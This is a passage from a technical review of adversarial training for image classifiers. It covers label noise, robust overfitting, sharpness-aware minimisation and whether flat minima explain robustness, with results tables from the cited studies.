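Sanyal and colleagues tested this on MNIST by giving random labels to 15% of the images. A convolutional network with standard training fitted every training label. The same network with adversarial training, at $\epsilon = 0.3$, misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

It also left only a small share of the wrong labels unfitted. If the experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, 9,000 of them received random labels, about 8,100 of which were wrong, and the network must have fitted nearly nine in ten of those. One reason may be that two handwritten 7s usually differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel. The regions within $\epsilon = 0.3$ of each image then don't overlap, so the network can give them different classes, even if doing so is difficult. The experiment is strong evidence that adversarial training resists wrong labels selectively,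 but it doesn't show that the training keeps the network from fitting most of them.

Sanyal and colleagues also report that two forms of adversarial training fitted none of the labelling mistakes they identified in MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas standard training fitted them all. But they looked for mistakes by inspecting the training errors of the adversarially trained networks, so they would have missed any mistake that those networks had fitted. The experiment with random labels is better evidence because they knew in advance which labels to check.

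The drawback is that an unusual image with a correct label looks much like an ordinary image with a wrong one. A photograph of a rare breed of cat may resemble the dogs in the training set more than the other cats. A standard network can memorise the photograph and then recognise similar cats in the test set. An adversarially trained network tends not to fit it, and to misclassify the similar test images too.

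In both datasets, Sanyal and colleagues found pairs made up of a training image and a very similar test image that the standard network classified correctly and the adversarially trained one did not. On CIFAR-10, the training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong also had higher self-influence than the average for their class. Self-influence is a memorisation score like the one Paleka and Sanyal used.

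The loss of accuracy grows with the size of the training perturbation. For a ResNet-50 that they trained against Euclidean perturbations, accuracy on clean images was:

| Images | Standard training | Perturbations of 0.25 | Perturbations of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100.0% | 97.2% | 86.0% |
| Test set | 95.3% | 92.8% | 81.6% |

Rare images may not account for all of this loss. At the largest perturbation, the network misclassified 14% of its training images, which is a large share to attribute to rare images alone.

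### Robust overfitting and labels that no longer match

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, often soon after a cut in the learning rate, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting in 2020. The usual remedy is to use the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates its own label noise. Suppose an attack makes clear photographs of cats look slightly like dogs, and people would call 90% of the altered images cats and 10% dogs. Adversarial training still labels them all "cat", so by their definition about 10% of these labels are wrong, even if every label in the original dataset was right.

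They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of classes. In the example it is 0.1. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows, they prove that the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{a}{C} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,b$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. Around an image, the true probability of the assigned label has Lipschitz constant $C$, smallest curvature $a$ and largest curvature $b$. For small $\epsilon$, the bound grows with the perturbation size and the ambiguity of the clean images.

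The theorem requires $a$ to be positive, which means the probability has to curve upwards in every direction. That cannot hold around an image where the probability peaks. The bound also gives no information when $q = 1$, meaning every clean image is unambiguous. The bound is more useful for predicting what the mismatch depends on than for estimating its size.

This noise is closer to fixed label noise than to fresh label noise. The attack changes the image at each step, but the label stays the same. The network can therefore learn to predict that label with too much confidence, and there are no random label flips to keep the weights moving.

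Several experiments fit the account. Dong and colleagues adversarially perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by up to 16/255, and then used standard training on them with their original labels. The network overfitted markedly. It did not overfit on the unperturbed images, or on images with random Gaussian perturbations, even at a size of 80/255. So the problem does not require the attack to adapt during training, but perturbing the images is not enough to cause it.

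In adversarial training, overfitting disappeared when the perturbations were small or when the data included only images that other networks classified with high confidence. With a large network and a constant learning rate, robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In standard training, test error can also fall, rise and fall again, usually when many training labels are wrong.

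Bartoldson and colleagues provide more direct evidence that perturbations of the usual size can change what an image shows. They asked people to classify CIFAR-10 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. Attacks during training may change images less, particularly early on when the network is less robust, because perturbations made for a robust network are more likely to fool people too. The mismatch is probably still not negligible, and it means 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would not be a sensible target on this dataset.

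### Correcting the labels

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to train one network adversarially and use its predictions as labels for a second. The new label for a perturbed image $x'$ is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x')}{T}\right) + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

where $f(x')$ are the first network's scores, $y$ puts all its weight on the original class, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. They choose both by finding the values that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images, which for CIFAR-10 gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. If the softened prediction for "cat" is 0.7, the new label gives "cat" a weight of $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76$.

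They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 and testing with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset | Original labels, best point | Original labels, end of training | Corrected labels, best point | Corrected labels, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

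At the end of training, the correction adds 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly eliminates the late decline. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at its best point achieves most of that gain without new labels, leaving the correction 1.7 points ahead. Early stopping also lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points, which gives the correction a further advantage.

The results support the explanation but don't prove it, because softer labels also discourage very large scores. Uniform label smoothing, which ignores what an attack did to the image, also helps: Pang and colleagues gained 0.7 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack with moderate smoothing. This gain is small but probably real, unlike the large apparent robustness of smoothed networks in standard training. Labels based on each perturbed image gave about twice the improvement, though in a different experiment. In Gowal and colleagues'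 tests, smoothing the labels of only the extra images slightly reduced robust accuracy.

### Learning rate and gradient noise late in training

Label mismatch doesn't by itself explain why robust overfitting so often begins after a cut in the learning rate. Xu and Zhang approach this by following how much SGD makes the weights fluctuate during training. Consider a direction in which the adversarial loss has curvature $h$ and the batch gradient has variance $\gamma$. With momentum $\beta$, the weights settle into fluctuations of variance

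$$v = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\beta)\,h\left(2 - \frac{\eta h}{1+\beta}\right)}$$

Their upper bound on the expected adversarial loss includes, for each direction,

$$\tfrac12 h v - c\log v$$

with a positive constant $c$. The first part is the loss that the fluctuations add. The second is a complexity penalty, which grows as training pins the weights down more precisely.

They tracked these quantities in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and momentum $\beta = 0.9$. The learning rate $\eta$ started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. At the first cut, the fluctuations shrank and robust accuracy jumped. The cut also raised the stability limit on curvature, $2(1+\beta)/\eta$, from 38 to 380. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient noise doubled, while robust test accuracy declined.

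Xu and Zhang attribute the decline to the growth of $\frac12 hv$. But in their formula $h$ cancels except in the last bracket, so higher curvature has little effect until it approaches the stability limit. Most of the growth may therefore come from gradient noise. In standard training, curvature and noise both fell almost to zero at the lowest learning rate, as we would expect when a network fits its labels under cross-entropy. In adversarial training, the network didn't reach that state, and its curvature stayed much higher.

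They also compared batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Curvature was similar at all three sizes, but with larger batches there was far less gradient noise and robust accuracy fell more late in training. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' results at a fixed learning rate. Under the bound, an intermediate batch size could be best, because a larger batch reduces $v$, which lowers the first part of the bound and raises the second. For a given direction, the sum of the two parts is lowest at $v = 2c/h$.

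But the explanations of the late decline and the batch-size effect link gradient noise to robust accuracy in opposite ways. Robust accuracy falls as noise grows within a single run, whereas between runs it falls further when there is less noise. Xu and Zhang emphasise the first part of the bound in one case and the second part in the other, so the theory can accommodate both results without having clearly predicted either. Repeating the comparison with the learning rate scaled to the batch size would show whether robust overfitting depends on the batch size itself or on $\eta/B$.

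## Tests of whether flatness explains robustness

Gradient noise could make a network robust in three steps: the noise leads SGD to a flat minimum, the flat minimum gives a function with small input gradients, and small input gradients make adversarial attacks less likely to succeed. Comparing runs with different batch sizes can't confirm this explanation, because changing the batch size changes several things at once. A better test is to change one step directly, for example by removing the noise or favouring flat minima, and measure the effect on the later steps.

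### Training without batch noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed batch noise altogether. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every step. At first its accuracy was 20 points below that of ordinary SGD, so they changed the training settings one after another:

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
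|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's norm | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

SGD's finite steps implicitly impose a penalty on batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to the loss explicitly, using blocks of 32 images that stayed the same throughout training.

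About nine-tenths of the gap closed before the penalty was added, so most of the gap came from too few steps and unstable training. The penalty closed the rest. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as we would expect if small batches already had much the same effect.

These runs were still partly random because the training code cropped and mirrored images at random. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these random changes with a fixed set of ten versions of each image, full-batch training reached 95.1% accuracy and SGD reached 95.2% on the same set, so batch noise is not necessary for good accuracy on this dataset.

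The evidence about flatness is weaker, because it comes from plots of the loss along a random direction in weight space. Plain full-batch training ended in a narrow valley, but the valley looked about as wide as SGD's when the gradient limit and the penalty were added. If the plots are reliable, flatness and accuracy recovered together, so flatness could still be what matters, with noise as only one way of reaching it. The accuracies are for unperturbed images, so they don't show whether the full-batch network is as smooth or as robust as the SGD network. Measuring input gradients and running the same strong attack on both networks would test this.

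### Steering training towards flat minima

Dherin and colleagues tested the link between flatness and smoothness with a similar penalty on the squared norm of the batch gradient. Stronger penalties gave lower geometric complexity. Weight decay also lowered it, as did a penalty on the largest factor by which each layer stretches its input. This is more direct evidence than Gamba and colleagues' finding that curvature and steepness rise and fall together with network width. However, smaller scores could again account for part of the drop in geometric complexity.

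Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a popular way of seeking flat minima. It tries to lower the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Each step has two parts:

$$\theta' = \theta_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t)\|}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta')$$

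SAM first moves the weights uphill on the loss by a distance $\rho$, much as FGSM does with an image. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In the two-weight network $abx$, moving 0.1 uphill from the minimum at $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ raises the loss to about 0.022, but the same move from the minimum at $a = b = 1$ raises it to only about 0.011. SAM therefore favours the balanced weights. However, the network computes the same function at both minima, so experiments are needed to determine whether SAM improves robustness.

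Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by 1/255, and AutoAttack could move the whole image a Euclidean distance of 32/255, or about 0.125:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
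|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 63.4 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95.5 | 66.7 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 per pixel | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

With $\rho = 0.4$, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 20 points without lowering clean accuracy. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 12 points, but testing with FGSM alone would have missed this gain because accuracy under FGSM was about 63% with or without SAM.

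The attacks were very small, though. One brightness step per pixel is an eighth of the usual perturbation on CIFAR-10, and at the usual size PGD fools an ordinary network on every image. SAM seems to increase the perturbation an attacker needs without making the network robust by the usual standard. The gain also depends on the architecture. In another comparison, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4 points for a Wide-ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

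SAM might improve robustness by changing which features a network uses. Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier in which one input coordinate usually matches the label and is too large for an attacker to reverse. Many other coordinates are weakly informative and easy to reverse. SAM with a small radius $\rho$ increases the relative weight on the robust coordinate by a fraction of about $2\rho^2/3$, which is 11% for $\rho = 0.4$. Adversarial training doubles that relative weight if its perturbations are half the size of the average signal in the weak coordinates. The model correctly predicts the direction of both effects, but its radii aren't comparable with those in a deep network.

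SAM's benefits may not all come from flatness, either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) analyses two-layer ReLU networks and proves that every flattest solution does well on new data for some architectures, while some of the flattest solutions do badly for others. In some of the latter cases, training that seeks flatness still finds a solution that does well. These results concern ordinary accuracy, but a gain in robustness under SAM likewise doesn't prove that low curvature caused it.

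### Penalising the input gradient

Penalising the input gradient tests whether smoothness leads to robustness, without involving flatness. Dherin and colleagues point out that the geometric complexity of a linear model equals the sum of its squared weights, so penalising it is the same as weight decay. If the classes are separable and the loss is logistic, a very weak penalty of this kind leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, so in this case penalising for smoothness improves robustness.

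In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, though, training can satisfy such penalties by rescaling the scores. Shrinking the scores lowers a penalty on their gradients, and enlarging them can lower a penalty on the gradient of the loss. If the margin is 2 and its input gradient has norm 10, tripling every score cuts the norm of the logistic loss's input gradient from 1.19 to 0.07 but leaves the decision boundary about 0.2 away.

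Adversarial training is approximately a penalty on the loss gradient when perturbations are small, but enlarging the scores doesn't reduce the adversarial loss in the same way. If the classifier in this example is linear and an attacker can move the input by 0.3, the attack crosses the boundary. Tripling the scores then raises the loss on the perturbed input from 1.3 to 3.0. To lower this loss substantially, training has to move the boundary farther from the original input.

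Runs with very small training perturbations are therefore useful evidence about what penalising steepness does. Zhang and colleagues include some on CIFAR-100, again tested with AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 32/255:

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
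| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Training against perturbations half the size of the test attack raised robust accuracy by 46 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. SAM raised robust accuracy by 19 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. Making the training perturbations eight times larger lowered clean accuracy by another 10 points and didn't improve robustness to this attack, although it would probably help against stronger ones. Controlling how the loss changes with the input thus improved robustness much more than seeking flatness in the weights did.

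### What adversarial training does to curvature

Yao and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction by imposing robustness and measuring curvature. They took ordinarily trained networks and trained them adversarially for five more epochs on MNIST and ten more on CIFAR-10. They used the same batch size and other settings for all five kinds of training attack. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were noticeably smaller afterwards.

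On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with FGSM lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 72% and raised accuracy on FGSM images from 15% to 63%. The 63% figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because Yao and colleagues made those images to fool the original network, and images made to fool the retrained one would be harder for it to classify. It would also have been useful to give a network the same extra epochs of ordinary training, to test whether the adversarial training caused the change in curvature.

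Even if the drop in curvature is real, it doesn't show that flatness causes robustness, because here robustness came first. Flatness and robustness could change together because the first layer's weight gradient and the input gradient share a factor. In that case, SAM, which targets flatness, and adversarial training, which targets robustness, could each affect both flatness and smoothness.

Xu and Zhang found that curvature stays higher in adversarial training, but they measured the curvature of the loss on perturbed images, so their finding need not conflict with this.

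### Comparing many adversarially trained networks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with a ResNet-18. They perturbed each layer's weights at random by up to half the layer's norm, then attacked the images again. Their measure of sharpness is the rise in loss on the attacked images, averaged over ten such perturbations. Because the perturbations scale with the weights, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant and compensating elsewhere doesn't change the result.

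Across networks, sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. The correlation fell to 0.54 when sharpness was measured with the worst weight perturbation instead of the average. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. This eigenvalue was 1,990 for the basic network, and rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

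Here are some of the results, with error under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Change to adversarial training | Sharpness | Error at end of training | Error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| SiLU, a smoother activation than ReLU | 1.71 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 56.2% | 55.5% |
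| Adversarial weight perturbation, which resembles adding SAM | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Flatter networks are generally more robust at the end of training, but there are clear exceptions. SiLU made the network both sharper and more robust. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network in the table, but its error was ten points higher than that of the network trained with extra images.

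Early stopping removes most of the differences. With early stopping, networks trained without the extra images have errors between 53.6% and 56.9%. Stutz and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, so a gap of a point or two could be chance. Flatness therefore seems mainly a sign of how far a network has overfitted. In the basic run, sharpness and the loss on attacked test images rose together once robust overfitting began.

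Measuring robustness by loss also makes the correlation harder to interpret. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of about 2.3, and the overfitted networks had losses well above that. In this range, a lower loss mostly means less confidence in wrong answers. Confidence probably affects sharpness too, since sharpness is measured on the same loss. When Stutz and colleagues used error instead, the relationship was still visible but less simple.

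Comparing the two rows on labels separates the effect of random noise from the effect of the average labels. Stutz and colleagues say that label noise and label smoothing give the same labels on average, which suggests that they redrew the noise during training. Noise cut the final error by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for smoothing, and also gave the flatter network. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the additional randomness may explain the difference, which would fit the theory of fresh label noise. However, the benefit is protection from late overfitting, since with early stopping the network trained with label noise was no better than the basic one.

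Smaller batches also improved robustness in their experiments, but plots of the loss along random directions did not show a flatter minimum. Batch size could therefore affect robustness other than through flatness. However, Stutz and colleagues warn that such plots do not reliably measure flatness, so Geiping and colleagues' plots are also weaker evidence.

These results concern the flatness of the loss on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss, which batch noise and label noise affect in standard training, can't be expected to correlate with robustness. Their study therefore bears more on why adversarial training overfits than on whether batch noise and label noise affect robustness through flatness.

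### Sharpness and ordinary accuracy

Even the older claim that flat minima give better accuracy has weakened. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change in proportion to its size and so avoids the rescaling objection. In one test, they let each weight change by up to 0.2% and used Auto-PGD to find the change that raised the loss most.

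They applied this to 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, on ordinary test images and on several altered versions of ImageNet. A negative correlation means that sharper networks tended to make fewer errors. In a wider set of experiments that included language models, sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, which could go with better or worse accuracy depending on the task.

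Andriushchenko and colleagues did not study adversarial attacks in this paper, but the same problem could affect studies of robustness. If a higher learning rate lowers curvature and independently improves robustness, low curvature and robustness will correlate across networks even if neither affects the other. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new sharpness measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, so the negative results may not apply to every measure.

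### Flat regions around adversarial images

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied flatness at individual images, before and during an attack. Their measure uses only the last layer's weights $w$ and the features $\phi(x)$ that feed into it. If $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, the relative sharpness under cross-entropy is

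$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The sum depends only on the network's confidence, not on whether its prediction is right. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when the network is 99% sure.

Walter and colleagues followed this measure during a ten-step PGD attack of the usual size on CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose as the image approached the decision boundary, peaked there, and fell almost to zero on the other side, while the loss kept rising. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network was confident and wrong, which they call the Uncanny Valley. They found it in four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so flatness at an image does not indicate that the prediction is correct.

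In another experiment, Walter and colleagues changed flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the network more confident and the loss flatter. Along the path of a weak attack, the loss of a strongly flattened network stayed almost constant and then rose suddenly. They conclude that flatness gives local robustness, meaning that small perturbations barely change the loss.

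However, the flattening did not improve robustness as it is usually defined. If the last layer has no constant terms, multiplying its weights by a positive number only rescales the scores, which changes neither the predicted classes nor the adversarial error.

Walter and colleagues also use relative sharpness to derive a limit on how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this limit can fail. The derivation drops the first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. But at a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples can be nonzero as long as they cancel.

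Opazo's counterexample uses label noise that no network can memorise. Three training examples share the input $x = 1$, but two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and no single example has zero gradient. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the supposed limit.

The missing first-order term also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted the last layer's input features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For a shift of 0.1% of the features' length, the first-order term was typically about ten times the curvature term. The actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term for all 2,048 test images in every network.

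Relative sharpness can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer adds the same amount to every score, which changes no probability but can make relative sharpness arbitrarily large. In each of the five networks, Opazo used such a shift to make relative sharpness 100 times larger, then trained the shifted and unshifted copies for one step with relative sharpness in the objective. After that step, some of the predicted probabilities of the two copies, which had been identical, differed by at least 0.99. The result of an experiment that imposes flatness through this measure therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network starts with.

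Opazo's corrected limit does not use the curvature of the loss in the weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, then shifting the features by $v$ raises the loss by at most

$$\|g\|\,\|v\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|v\|^2$$

This limit holds for any shift and at any point in training. But an attacker changes the image rather than the features, so turning the limit into a guarantee for images requires a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers.
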